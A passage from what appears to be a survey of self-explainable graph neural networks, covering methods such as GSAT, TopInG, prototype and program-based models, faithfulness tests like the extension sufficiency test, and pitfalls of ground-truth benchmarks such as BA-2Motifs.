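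These AUC values can make the explanations look better than they are. On Spurious-Motif at 0.5, 57% of GMT-sam's five highest-ranked edges belong to the motif, compared with 47% for GSAT, so about two of GMT-sam's top five edges are outside the motif. The underlying network also affects accuracy more than the explanation method does. PNA, a message-passing network that combines several kinds of aggregation, reaches 68.2% accuracy on this dataset without an extractor, compared with 60.1% for GMT-sam with GIN.

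### Separating the subgraph by its topology

GSAT and GMT score each edge independently, given the node vectors. *TopInG* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds a term that depends on the overall shape of the selected subgraph. It addresses classes whose members have different relevant subgraphs, such as drugs that produce the same effect through different chemical groups.

TopInG starts with the nodes alone and adds edges from the highest score to the lowest. It uses persistent homology to record when connected pieces merge and when cycles close. Suppose a triangle has edge scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and a square in the background has 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. If an edge with score $s$ enters at time $1 - s$, the triangle closes at time 0.2 and the square at 0.8. A large gap between these times suggests that the scores separate the graph into two distinct parts.

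Each record is a collection of intervals, one for the lifetime of each piece or cycle. TopInG compares the records of the selected part and the remainder using the bottleneck distance, which pairs up the intervals as well as possible and takes the largest mismatch. Over many graphs, this gives a distance $d_{\mathrm{topo}}$ between two distributions of records, and the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} - \alpha\, d_{\mathrm{topo}}.$$

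Lowering the loss therefore makes the two parts more different in shape. Computing the exact distance requires too much computation, so TopInG uses a lower bound based on eight learned functions. Another term pulls the edge scores towards two clusters, centred on 0.25 and 0.75. This term replaces GSAT's single target $r$. If $r$ is badly tuned, all the scores can collapse towards it.

Xin and colleagues prove that the loss has a unique best solution, with score 1 for every relevant edge and 0 for every other edge. They assume that the relevant subgraph has fewer edges than the rest of the graph and that removing any part of it loses information about the label. Unlike GSAT's theorem, theirs allows a class to have several different relevant subgraphs. But the theorem leaves out the clustering term, which favours scores near 0.25 and 0.75 over 0 and 1.

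The table compares explanation AUC for two underlying networks. CINPP is a more expressive network that also passes messages between larger structures such as rings. In BA-HouseOrGrid, either a house or a grid can be the relevant part.

| Dataset | GSAT, GIN | TopInG, GIN | GSAT, CINPP | TopInG, CINPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious-Motif, 0.5 | 74.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 | 95.1 |
| Spurious-Motif, 0.9 | 65.3 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 92.8 |
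| BA-HouseOrGrid | 83.6 | 88.6 | 69.3 | 100.0 |
| Benzene | 91.6 | 98.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 |
| Mutag | 99.4 | 95.8 | 97.3 | 96.4 |

TopInG does better on every dataset except Mutag. One likely reason is that the relevant groups in Mutag, NO₂ and NH₂, contain no cycles, so half of the topological record is empty for them, whereas the relevant part in the Benzene dataset is a ring.

Xin and colleagues compare TopInG with GMT-lin but not with GMT-sam, which was the stronger version in most of the tests by Chen and colleagues. Both papers report the same GSAT results for GIN on Spurious-Motif, so their figures are probably comparable. With GIN, GMT-sam has the higher AUC at the 0.5 setting (85.5 against 79.5), while TopInG has the higher AUC at 0.9 (80.8 against 73.5). GMT-sam is more accurate at both settings. On BA-HouseOrGrid, the post-hoc method MAGE scored 99.9, so training the explanation together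 with the model is not always an advantage.

TopInG's prediction head receives the topological records of both the displayed subgraph and the rest of the graph, so the part that isn't displayed can still affect the predicted class.

In an ablation that removed the clustering term, TopInG's explanations on BA-HouseGrid had an AUC of 98.8, but its classification accuracy was 52.1%, close to guessing. The extractor can therefore find the motif even when the model fails to use it to predict the label.

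### Prototypes as stored examples

A model with input masks gives a separate subgraph for each prediction, so a reader still has to work out what the subgraphs have in common. Prototype models such as ProtGNN (2022) and PGIB (2023) store learned vectors, called prototypes, for each class. The model compares an input's vector with the prototypes and uses the weighted similarities to predict the class. To show a prototype to people, the model finds a training subgraph whose vector is close to it. PGIB combines prototypes with an information bottleneck that extracts a subgraph from each input.

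If a prototype represents a class, removing it should change the predictions for that class. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*. They ranked the prototypes by how much their weights differed between classes, removed the top half, and measured the fall in the probability of the correct class. They then repeated the measurement with only the top half kept. The table gives the falls in percentage points, alongside results for GraphOracle, their own model.

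| Model | MUTAG, top half removed | MUTAG, only top half kept | Mutagenicity, top half removed | Mutagenicity, only top half kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| PGIB | −0.3 | 21.5 | 4.1 | 14.3 |
| GraphOracle | 32.8 | 0.1 | 20.9 | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the prototypes of ProtGNN and PGIB are not faithful explanations of a class. For ProtGNN on Mutagenicity, redundancy would explain the numbers just as well. The probabilities hardly change whichever half of the prototypes is missing, so either half is enough by itself. The model may use the top-ranked prototypes but have near copies of them in the other half. Even then, the ranking gives a reader no good reason to look at one prototype rather than another.

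PGIB's results are harder to interpret. It joins the vector of the input's own subgraph to the prototype information, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of its predictions to the subgraph vector. But PGIB reached only 54% accuracy on BA-2Motifs in these experiments, compared with 99.8% for GIN. It had barely learned the task, so these results are weak evidence about the method in general.

GraphOracle replaces prototypes with actual subgraphs, which it collects before training by random walks from well-connected nodes. It computes the similarity between the input's vector and each stored subgraph's vector, then passes the similarities through fully connected layers. A penalty encourages the model to associate each subgraph mainly with one class. The weights in the last layer are supposed to show how much each class depends on each subgraph.

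As the formulas are written, this holds only with a single layer. GraphOracle uses two layers by default, so each weight in the last layer belongs to a hidden unit that mixes the similarities to all the subgraphs. Removing the top half has a large effect, which suggests that the ranking is still informative. A high similarity does not mean that the input contains the stored subgraph, since the model compares only their vectors.

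On MUTAG, GraphOracle's top subgraph for the mutagenic class contains a nitro group (NO₂), and Liu and colleagues count this as a match with the known cause. But every compound in MUTAG has a nitro group, so the match is weak evidence that GraphOracle found what distinguishes the classes.

### Concepts at several levels

*Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues, 2026) builds explanations from concepts, which are clusters of similar vectors inside the network. The model first groups nodes with similar neighbourhoods. It then softly divides each input into a fixed number of subgraphs and processes the graph once for each, giving extra weight to the nodes assigned to that subgraph. Each subgraph gets an importance score between 0 and 1, and the model uses the list of scores to make its final prediction. *From GNNs to Trees* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also works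 at several levels, but by repeatedly merging nodes into coarser graphs.

To check whether the concepts contain enough information for the task, Magister and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict the label from them. The table shows the tree's accuracy with and without the importance scores. In the Grid dataset, a graph is positive if it contains a grid. In Grid-House, a graph is positive if it contains a grid or a house but not both. In House-Colour, the class depends on the colour of an attached house.

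| Dataset | Subgraph concepts only (%) | Concepts and importance scores (%) | Full network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 61.6 | 97.6 | 99.4 |
| Grid-House | 57.4 | 82.3 | 89.5 |
| House-Colour | 50.4 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| Mutagenicity | 56.6 | 76.7 | 80.5 |

Predictions from the concepts alone are little better than guessing. Almost all the information about the class is in the importance scores, which are difficult to interpret. In one Grid-House example, the subgraph that contained both motifs scored 0.76, while pieces of the background scored between 0.55 and 0.74. A higher score does not necessarily mean that a subgraph matters more, because training does not prevent the network from using low scores as the signal.

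The example also shows a problem with fixing the number of subgraphs in advance. The model put the grid and the house into one subgraph although they were not connected. The class depends on whether one or both are present, so a reader would want to see them separately.

### Patterns written as programs

*GDLNN* (Jeon and Park, 2025) stores patterns as short programs in a language for describing graphs. Each program lists nodes and edges and gives a permitted range for each of their features. A program for a nitro group, for example, would list a nitrogen node, two different oxygen nodes, and an edge from the nitrogen to each oxygen. The program outputs 1 if the input contains a match and 0 otherwise.

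GDLNN does not learn these programs by gradient descent. It searches for one good program per training graph and keeps the best. The score of a program $P$ for class $y$ is

$$\mathrm{Score}(P, y) = \frac{\text{matching graphs of class } y}{\text{all matching graphs} + \epsilon}.$$

A larger constant $\epsilon$ makes the search favour common patterns more. Suppose one program matches 40 graphs of the right class and 2 others, while a second matches only 3 graphs, all of the right class. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the second program scores higher (0.97 against 0.95), but with $\epsilon = 1$, the first does (0.93 against 0.75).

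The outputs of the chosen programs form a list of zeros and ones, which an MLP uses to predict the class. GDLNN scored 83.3% on NCI1 and 68.3% on ENZYMES, compared with 81.3% and 64.3% for GIN in the same tests. On PROTEINS it scored 68.1%, below GIN's 71.3%. It classified every MUTAG test molecule correctly, but each test set has only about 20 molecules.

Each feature has an exact meaning, but the MLP makes its effect on the class hard to read, as it does with structural masks. There can also be as many programs as training graphs. Jeon and Park therefore use LIME, a general post-hoc method that fits a simple model around one prediction, to find the programs that mattered. They then remove nodes from the input as long as those programs still match, and display what is left. They report that these explanations are better than the ones SubgraphX, a post-hoc method for graph networks, produces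 for ordinary graph networks.

### Comparison with structural masks

| What the reader sees | Where the shape comes from | Same for every input | How the model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural mask | Training adjusts its edges and labels | Yes | A graph kernel compares it with the input |
| Input mask (GSAT, GMT, TopInG) | The current input | No | Its scores weight or sample the input's edges |
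| Prototype (ProtGNN, PGIB) | A training subgraph near a learned vector | Yes | The model compares vectors, not drawings |
| Subgraph concept | A cluster, shown through example graphs | The cluster is, the subgraph is not | Its importance score goes to the prediction head |
| Program (GDLNN) | A search through the training graphs | Yes | The model checks whether the input contains it |

An input mask is the most useful of these for a question about one molecule, because it highlights particular atoms and bonds. It can't contain a shape that is absent from the input, whereas a structural mask can come to resemble graphs that no chemist would recognise. But highlighting a nitro group in one molecule doesn't show whether the model would treat it the same way in another.

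Prototypes resemble structural masks because both are small graphs that belong to the model. However, the model computes with a structural mask as a graph, while it computes with a prototype as a vector that the drawn graph only illustrates. If message passing produced that vector, any graph that the 1-WL test cannot distinguish from the drawn one would illustrate it equally well.

Programs avoid this ambiguity because a program that requires a triangle never matches a graph without one. However, they don't allow partial matches. If one atom in a six-carbon ring is changed, a structural mask can still respond weakly, but a program that requires six carbons outputs 0.

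## When the displayed subgraph is not the reason for the prediction

A self-explainable model can highlight a nitro group and still base its prediction on something else. Comparing the highlighted part with a known motif would not reveal this, so researchers edit the input and check whether the prediction changes. A faithful explanation displays a subgraph that is both sufficient, meaning the prediction stays the same whatever happens to the rest of the graph, and necessary, meaning that changing the subgraph changes the prediction.

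### Sufficiency and necessity

Let $R$ be the displayed subgraph of an input $G$, and let $C$ be the rest of $G$. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, measure the two properties as

$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = \exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}[\Delta(G,G')]\big), \qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R) = 1 - \exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}[\Delta(G,G')]\big).$$

Here $\Delta(G,G')$ is 1 if the model predicts a different class for the edited graph $G'$ and 0 otherwise. Edited graphs drawn from $p_R$ differ from $G$ only in $C$, and those drawn from $p_C$ differ only in $R$. The faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of the two values, so it is 0 if either is 0.

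Suppose a classifier detects triangles, and its input is a triangle with a tail of two edges. Each edit deletes one edge at random.

| Displayed part | Suf | Nec | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triangle | 1 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Two edges of the triangle | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| The whole graph | 1 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| The tail | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |

The triangle correctly scores highest, but its score stays below 1 because Nec cannot exceed $1 - 1/e \approx 0.63$ in this version. The whole graph is perfectly sufficient because nothing remains outside it to change, so only necessity lowers its overall score.

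### Self-explainable models against random subgraphs

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested GISST, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, another prototype model. One of their measures, Fid⁻, is how often a right answer becomes wrong, or a wrong one right, when the model is given only the displayed subgraph. Lower values mean better sufficiency. The second value in each cell below is Fid⁻ for random subgraphs of the same size. BBBP is a dataset of compounds labeled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier, and the labels in BAMultiShapes depend on combinations of planted motifs.

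| Dataset | GISST | PIGNN+P | PIGNN+T | ProtGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.14 / 0.23 |
| MUTAG | 0.31 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.40 / 0.51 | 0.10 / 0.18 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.14 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.21 / 0.57 | – |
| BAMultiShapes | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.46 / 0.56 | – |

The models' own subgraphs beat random ones in 11 of the 14 cases, though many of the differences are within the spread between runs. The results were worse for necessity, which Christiansen and colleagues tested by giving the model only the part of the graph it had not displayed. On that test, the models' subgraphs beat random ones in seven of 14 cases.

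PIGNN+P on BA-2Motifs is the clearest failure. It classified every test graph correctly, and it still classified almost all of them correctly when given only the part of each graph outside its explanation. The model could therefore do without the subgraph displayed as the explanation.

Good scores can also mislead. ProtGNN's class probabilities on MUTAG hardly changed when the model received only its displayed subgraph, but they also hardly changed when it received a random subgraph instead.

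### Scores that depend on the edits

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) proves that changing the graph edits used to compute a sufficiency or necessity score can move the score across its whole range. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless it is reported with the edits used.

Some common edits also fail to reveal irrelevant parts of an explanation. If the necessity test deletes the entire displayed subgraph, the triangle and the whole graph in the example above look equally necessary, because both deletions remove the triangle. Deleting each displayed edge independently at random has a similar flaw, because the chance of removing a particular relevant edge does not depend on how many irrelevant edges are displayed.

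Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges, set by the average graph size in the dataset. On a synthetic motif dataset, they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. The necessity score fell from 54% to 34% with their method, but rose from 18% to 21% with independent deletions.

Perfect faithfulness isn't always a useful goal. If the layers of a network such as GIN always map different inputs to different outputs, deleting any part of the graph changes the class probabilities at least slightly. The only explanation that leaves these probabilities unchanged is then the whole graph, whatever the network learned.

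Models with an extractor and a classifier can avoid this result in principle, because the classifier is supposed to use only the extracted part. In practice, the rest of the graph can still influence it in several ways:

- Edge scores are rarely exactly 0, so edges outside the explanation still carry messages.
- The readout may sum over all nodes, including those outside the explanation.
- The classifier may receive node vectors that the extractor has already computed from the whole graph.
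- A layer may give every node a summary of all the others.

Closing these gaps helped in some cases. Restricting the readout to the explanation raised faithfulness in 10 of 15 comparisons and left it unchanged in 4. Forcing scores to exactly 0 or 1 helped a model called RAGE, but it cut GSAT's accuracy on the motif dataset from 92% to 53%, probably because models with such scores are hard to train by gradient descent.

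Restricting the classifier's input to the explanation does not guarantee faithfulness. The extractor still processes the whole graph, so an edit outside the displayed subgraph can change which subgraph it selects, and thereby change the prediction.

### What the smallest subgraph says about the rule

Besides defining the scores above, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* analyses what the usual training losses favour. Azzolin and colleagues consider a model that makes no errors, whose extractor gives each edge either full relevance or none, and whose classifier returns the true label of any subgraph it receives. They prove that the losses of GISST, GSAT and GMT are lowest for such a model exactly when it displays the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction.

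When a label is defined by the presence of a motif, the smallest subgraph with the same label is a good explanation. If a graph is positive because it contains a triangle, that subgraph is a triangle. Putting back any other part of the input cannot remove the triangle, so the explanation is sufficient no matter which other parts are deleted.

The smallest subgraph can be much less informative about other rules. If the rule is that every node must have at least one edge, a hexagon satisfies it, but so does a single edge with its two endpoints, so the model may display any one edge. It would display the same thing if the rule were that the graph must contain an edge. The two rules give identical explanations for every graph that satisfies both, and collecting explanations over the whole dataset would not distinguish them.

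A prime implicant explanation $R$ is stricter because the prediction must stay the same for every graph between $R$ and $G$, and no smaller part of $R$ may have this property. If the rule is that every node needs an edge, the explanation must include an edge at every node, so a graph with 1,000 nodes needs at least 500 displayed edges. This explanation distinguishes the two rules, but few people would learn much from a drawing of 500 edges.

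Requiring an explanation to be necessary can enlarge it further. If the rule is that the graph must contain at least one edge, removing one displayed edge doesn't change the prediction as long as another edge remains. A single-edge explanation therefore has a faithfulness of 0, and only the full set of edges has a necessity score above 0.

Finding these stricter explanations is intractable in general, because it requires checking the model on every possible subgraph. If a BA-2Motifs graph has 25 edges and the model displays the six edges of the house, the other 19 can be kept or deleted in 524,288 ways.

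### A second channel for rules

Some rules are easier to state than to show as a subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose dual-channel networks, which pair a self-explainable network with a readable model. In their experiments, the readable model is a sparse linear function of the summed node features, so it can express a rule such as "more blue nodes than red". A small network, trained to rely on few inputs, combines the two channels.

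They tested the design on three synthetic tasks. When the task was to compare the numbers of red and blue nodes, the network used only the linear rule, and removing that channel cut accuracy from 100% to 50%. When the label depended on a motif, the network used only the subgraph channel. The third task required both a cycle and at least two red nodes, and the network used both channels and classified every test graph correctly.

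The rule can also help with unfamiliar graphs. On the cycle task, adding it to SMGNN, a self-explainable model that penalises the size of the explanation, raised accuracy on two shifted test sets from 55% to 93% and from 75% to 98%. But on one shifted version of the motif task, adding the rule lowered accuracy from 62% to 43%.

On five real datasets, the dual-channel versions stayed within about two points of the originals. For AIDS, a set of chemical compounds, they often used only the rule channel and scored 99%, compared with 97% without it. The number of nodes is enough to predict the label in that dataset, so a subgraph was the wrong form of explanation. When a dual-channel network uses its subgraph channel, that channel can still fail in the ways described here.

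### An accurate model that displays irrelevant nodes

If the classifier labels subgraphs correctly, the smallest subgraph is at least guaranteed to have the right label. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show that without this assumption, a model can be perfectly accurate while displaying a subgraph unrelated to its decision, which they call a degenerate explanation.

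Their main example is a dataset called RBGV. Each graph contains randomly connected red and blue nodes, plus one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Consider the following model:

1. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes.
2. If there are more blue nodes, it selects the violet node. Otherwise, it selects the green node.
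3. The classifier predicts "positive" for violet and "negative" for green.

This model's predictions are always correct, but its explanations would lead a reader to conclude that violet nodes make a graph positive, even though every graph contains exactly one violet node. The extractor computes the label from the red and blue nodes and passes it to the classifier as a code, but those nodes never appear in the explanation.

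A graph containing only a violet node does not have more blue nodes than red ones, so its true label is negative. But the classifier predicts positive, which the earlier theorem excluded.

### Why training permits it

SMGNN's loss shows why nothing in training rules this out. If $p_u$ is the relevance score of node $u$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|V|}\sum_u p_u + \frac{\lambda_2}{|V|}\sum_u H(p_u).$$

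The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises large explanations, and the third, where $H$ is the entropy, penalises scores that are neither 0 nor 1. No term depends on how the extractor chooses which nodes to display. The green-violet model makes no errors, displays one node, and gives every node a score of 0 or 1, so its loss is $\lambda_1/|V|$, the lowest possible for a non-empty explanation.

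GSAT's loss can also be lower for a single irrelevant node than for the true motif, if the extractor can signal the class with that node. With a target of $r = 0.7$, giving one node a score of 1 and leaving the rest at 0.7 makes the penalty $-\log 0.7 = 0.36$, before multiplying by its weight. Giving all five nodes of a house motif a score of 1 would make it 1.78.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that GSAT, GMT-lin, SMGNN and two other models can reach their lowest possible loss in this way if every graph contains a suitable node for each class. An extended version of the theorem uses small subgraphs that need not occur in every graph. The meaning of the code is also arbitrary, because exchanging green and violet in both the extractor and the classifier gives the same loss. Two models with the same loss can therefore display the same node for opposite classes.

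These proofs show that such solutions exist, but training may find others. The extractor must also be able to produce the code. In the RBGV example, an isolated node's score must depend on the colours of nodes it isn't connected to. Ordinary message passing would give the green node the same vector in every graph, which would make this code impossible. Azzolin and colleagues used a network in which every layer also gives each node a summary of the whole graph. *Reconsidering Faithfulness* had already identified this as one of the design features that cause leaks.

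### Tests that miss the failure

Someone who controls training can also train a model to give degenerate explanations on purpose, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. Azzolin and colleagues used such models to check faithfulness measures, because the displayed nodes are known to be irrelevant. They recorded the share of explanations that each measure flagged as unfaithful, allowing up to 50 edits per graph. The table gives the results for GSAT. The digit dataset represents handwritten digits as graphs of image patches. The sentence dataset represents sentences from film reviews as graphs of words, with an isolated comma and full stop added to each graph.

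| Test | RBGV (%) | Digits (%) | Mutagenicity (%) | Sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation (Fid⁻) | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 |
| Delete the explanation (Fid⁺) | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 |
| Delete random edges outside it (RFid⁻) | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 |
| Swap the rest with another graph's (Suf) | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 |
| Proposed test (EST) | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 |

Each of the older tests can fail on the green-violet model. Deleting edges leaves the numbers of red and blue nodes unchanged. The swap uses another graph of the same class, so the majority colour stays the same. Keeping only the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, and the extractor treats this tie as negative, which was the original prediction.

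Testing necessity does not help, because the classifier depends on the code. Deleting the green node removes that signal and changes the prediction, so the explanation passes as necessary. Requiring both sufficiency and necessity also fails, because the green node passes both Fid⁻ and Fid⁺.

### The extension sufficiency test

The proposed measure, the extension sufficiency test (EST), looks for any graph between the explanation and the full input that changes the prediction:

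$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big),$$

where $f$ is the whole model and $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. In practice, the test samples a limited number of graphs. It always keeps the displayed part, keeps each other node with probability one half, and then does the same for the remaining edges. A single changed prediction is enough to flag the explanation, whereas many older measures average over all their edits.

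Suppose an RBGV graph has three red nodes and two blue ones, and the model displays the green node. Of the 32 ways to keep or delete the five coloured nodes, six leave more blue nodes than red. Each sample therefore has a 19% chance of reversing the prediction, so 50 samples will almost certainly include a reversal.

With 60 red nodes and 20 blue ones, the chance per sample is about one in a million. This probably explains why EST flagged only about half of the planted explanations on RBGV. When Azzolin and colleagues allowed more samples, the share EST flagged for GSAT rose to about 65%, while the other tests levelled off at around 17% or did not improve.

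A test that flagged every explanation would also do well in the table, so the experiments also used models trained to display all the relevant information, such as the whole digit and its surroundings. EST flagged 1% to 7% of these models' explanations. Suf flagged 35% to 93%, so its 99% on digits and molecules is weaker evidence than it looks.

EST can also raise false alarms. Deleting half the atoms of a molecule can produce a graph unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms in order to miss fewer unfaithful explanations. The test also cannot detect irrelevant material in the displayed subgraph, so a model that displays its entire input always passes.

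### How often it arose without planting

Azzolin and colleagues then trained models in the usual way, with settings chosen to encourage small explanations. Besides GSAT and SMGNN, they used DIR, which displays a fixed share of the nodes. Ten combinations of model and dataset were accurate enough to examine. The last column describes example runs.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | Flagged by EST (%) | Typical explanation |
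|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | One red node or one blue node |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | Violet node if negative, a blue node if positive |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | Green and violet nodes if negative, nothing if positive |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | The digit and some background |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | Background |
| Mutagenicity | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | Scattered atoms |
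| Mutagenicity | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | Scattered atoms |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | The whole sentence |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | Punctuation or words such as "and" |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | Words that express emotion |

EST flagged about half or more of the explanations in seven of the ten cases. The test flags relevant but incomplete explanations as well as degenerate ones, so this is not the rate of degenerate explanations. For example, GSAT on RBGV displayed a node of the majority colour, which is relevant but doesn't show that the model compares two counts. The displayed nodes were plainly irrelevant in four cases: DIR and SMGNN on RBGV, SMGNN on digits, and DIR on sentences. The molecules are harder to judge because nobody knows exactly which atoms the models used.

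The older tests could also miss these natural cases. In one run of DIR on RBGV, Fid⁻ flagged none of the explanations and EST flagged 47%. But EST missed one of three example sentences for which DIR displayed only a comma and a full stop.

Azzolin and colleagues set some conditions that made failure more likely. They reduced the share of nodes that DIR displayed from 50% to 1% on RBGV and from 60% to 10% on sentences, and they strengthened SMGNN's penalties for the digit graphs. They also added the irrelevant isolated nodes to RBGV and the sentences. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce degenerate explanations, but not how common these are with typical settings. The background patches in the digit graphs are the most worrying case because nobody added them for the experiment.

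### Running a model on its own explanation

A check that needs less computation is to feed the displayed subgraph back into the same model and see whether it selects the same edges again. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* that on BA-2Motifs, the scores of the motif's edges stay stable, while those of some background edges change. Scores can change because the model computes them from node vectors, which depend on the surrounding edges, and those edges carry different weights in the second run.

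If the size penalty is too strong, the scores of the motif's edges become unstable as well. When Tai and colleagues increased SMGNN's penalty, the model's accuracy fell from around 95–97% to 81%, and the motif's edge scores became at least as sensitive to their surroundings as those of background edges.

Their correction lowers the score of each edge that changes between runs:

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\, m^{(1)}\big),$$

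where $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are the scores from the two runs and $\eta$ sets the strength. With $\eta = 1$, an edge whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.4 ends at 0.45, while one that moves from 0.80 to 0.78 stays at about 0.78. The correction needs no retraining and adds about 4–6% to the computation.

It improves how well the explanations match known motifs, but a stable explanation can still be degenerate. Given only the green node, the RBGV extractor would again find a tie and select green.

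### Whether structural masks can fail in the same way

A network with a single layer of structural masks has no extractor that processes the whole graph before selecting the subgraph to display. If such a network compares masks with neighbourhoods, a mask's response at the isolated green node depends only on that node, so the response is the same in every RBGV graph and cannot encode the majority colour.

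Structural masks can even express the RBGV rule in a form that lets a reader see the entire rule. Suppose a network compares whole graphs using walks of length 0 and has two masks, one consisting of a blue node and the other of a red node. Their responses are the numbers of blue and red nodes in the input graph, and a linear head with weights of 1 and −1 computes the difference.

This protection disappears if information can reach the head without passing through the masks. KerGNN, for example, also pools the original node attributes, so it could count the red and blue nodes from those attributes without using its masks. Stacking layers also weakens the protection, because a response in a later layer can depend on distant parts of the graph.

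Response maps can also fail the sufficiency test if a reader treats the brightest nodes as the explanation. In the earlier example of two triangles joined by an edge, the two nodes with the highest responses contribute 96 of the pooled total of 240. The other four contribute 144, and changing them could reverse the prediction.

Even when every response passes directly to the head, the displayed subgraph may not be the reason for the prediction. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that prototype models may be faithful to their prototypes but lose this guarantee when someone translates a prototype into a subgraph. Structural masks are already graphs, so they need no translation, but different masks can give identical responses. Setting a mask's response to zero therefore shows whether the network relies on that response, but not whether it relies on the shape in the drawing.

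Testing the shape requires a different edit, such as replacing a hexagon in the input with two separate triangles. A network that compares whole unlabelled graphs using random walks would respond identically to both. It would apply a mask drawn as a hexagon exactly as its formula prescribes without detecting a six-membered ring.

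## Benchmarks for comparing interpretable graph models

Most researchers compare explanations across models using data in which the cause of each label is known. They treat the nodes or edges responsible for the label as the correct explanation (the "ground truth") and score each model's explanation by how closely it agrees. The score is informative only if the network uses the nodes or edges that the ground truth marks.

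### Scoring an explanation of a house

A BA-2Motifs graph with a house motif has 26 edges, six in the house and 20 elsewhere. Suppose a model ranks the edges by importance and the house edges take ranks 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8.

- **Precision** is the share of the top-ranked edges that belong to the house. Four of the top six do, which gives 67%.
- **ROC-AUC**, the AUC of earlier sections, is the chance that a random house edge ranks above a random other edge. Of the 6 × 20 = 120 pairs, six are in the wrong order, because three house edges rank below two others. The AUC is 114/120 = 0.95.
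- **Intersection over union (IoU)** compares two sets of nodes. If the model highlights four of the house's five nodes and two others, the sets share four nodes out of seven, so the IoU is 0.57.

The AUC is much higher than the precision because it rises with every irrelevant edge ranked near the bottom. Adding 100 more such edges would raise the AUC to 0.99 but leave the precision at 67%.

For structural masks, the edit-distance score described earlier distinguishes poorly between the two motifs in BA-2Motifs. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge, so a mask that matches one motif exactly is only one edit away from the other.

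### Networks that use something else

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that a network can solve a task without using the planted pattern in the way the task's designers expected. An explainer that correctly identifies what the network used then gets a low score.

A network can learn only one class and predict the other by default. Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) found an example in *DT+GNN* by converting a trained graph network into decision trees, whose rules anyone can read. On BA-2Motifs, the trees predicted "house" if at least five nodes were in a state that marked house nodes, and "cycle" otherwise. The model classified every graph correctly without learning what a cycle is. Its explanation for a house highlighted all five nodes, but its explanation for a cycle gave high importance to only one. This looks like a bad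 explanation when compared with the planted cycle, although the model had no other evidence for its prediction.

A network may also need only part of a motif. In BA-2Motifs, triangles occur only in houses, so detecting the triangle is enough. If an explanation ranks the triangle's three edges first and the rest in random order, its expected AUC is 0.75 and its expected precision is 57%, even though it shows exactly what the network used. Müller and colleagues observed something similar on Tree-Cycles, where the task is to find the nodes on cycles attached to a binary tree. Apart from the root, only cycle nodes have degree two, so the model's decision trees checked whether a node's neighbours had degree two. They classified the nodes before any node could have received information from the whole cycle.

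A different problem arises when a graph contains several copies of a motif. Suppose one nitro group is enough for a "mutagenic" prediction and a molecule has three. Deleting any one doesn't change the prediction, so a method that deletes groups one at a time gives all three an importance of zero, while the ground truth marks all three as the cause.

Sometimes a signal other than the planted motif predicts the label. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) noticed that the average degree in BA-2Motifs is exactly 2 in graphs with a cycle and 2.08 in graphs with a house, so a threshold between the two values classifies every graph correctly. They therefore defined a second ground truth, the nodes with degree above three, which pull the average up. They scored the same explanations against both ground truths, using two post-hoc explainers, CAM and Integrated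 Gradients, on two message-passing networks, GC and GESN, the second of which keeps its message-passing weights random.

| Network | Explainer | AUC, planted motif | AUC, high-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | CAM | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| GESN | Integrated Gradients | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GIN | CAM | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| GIN | Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| GC | CAM | 0.84 | 0.97 |
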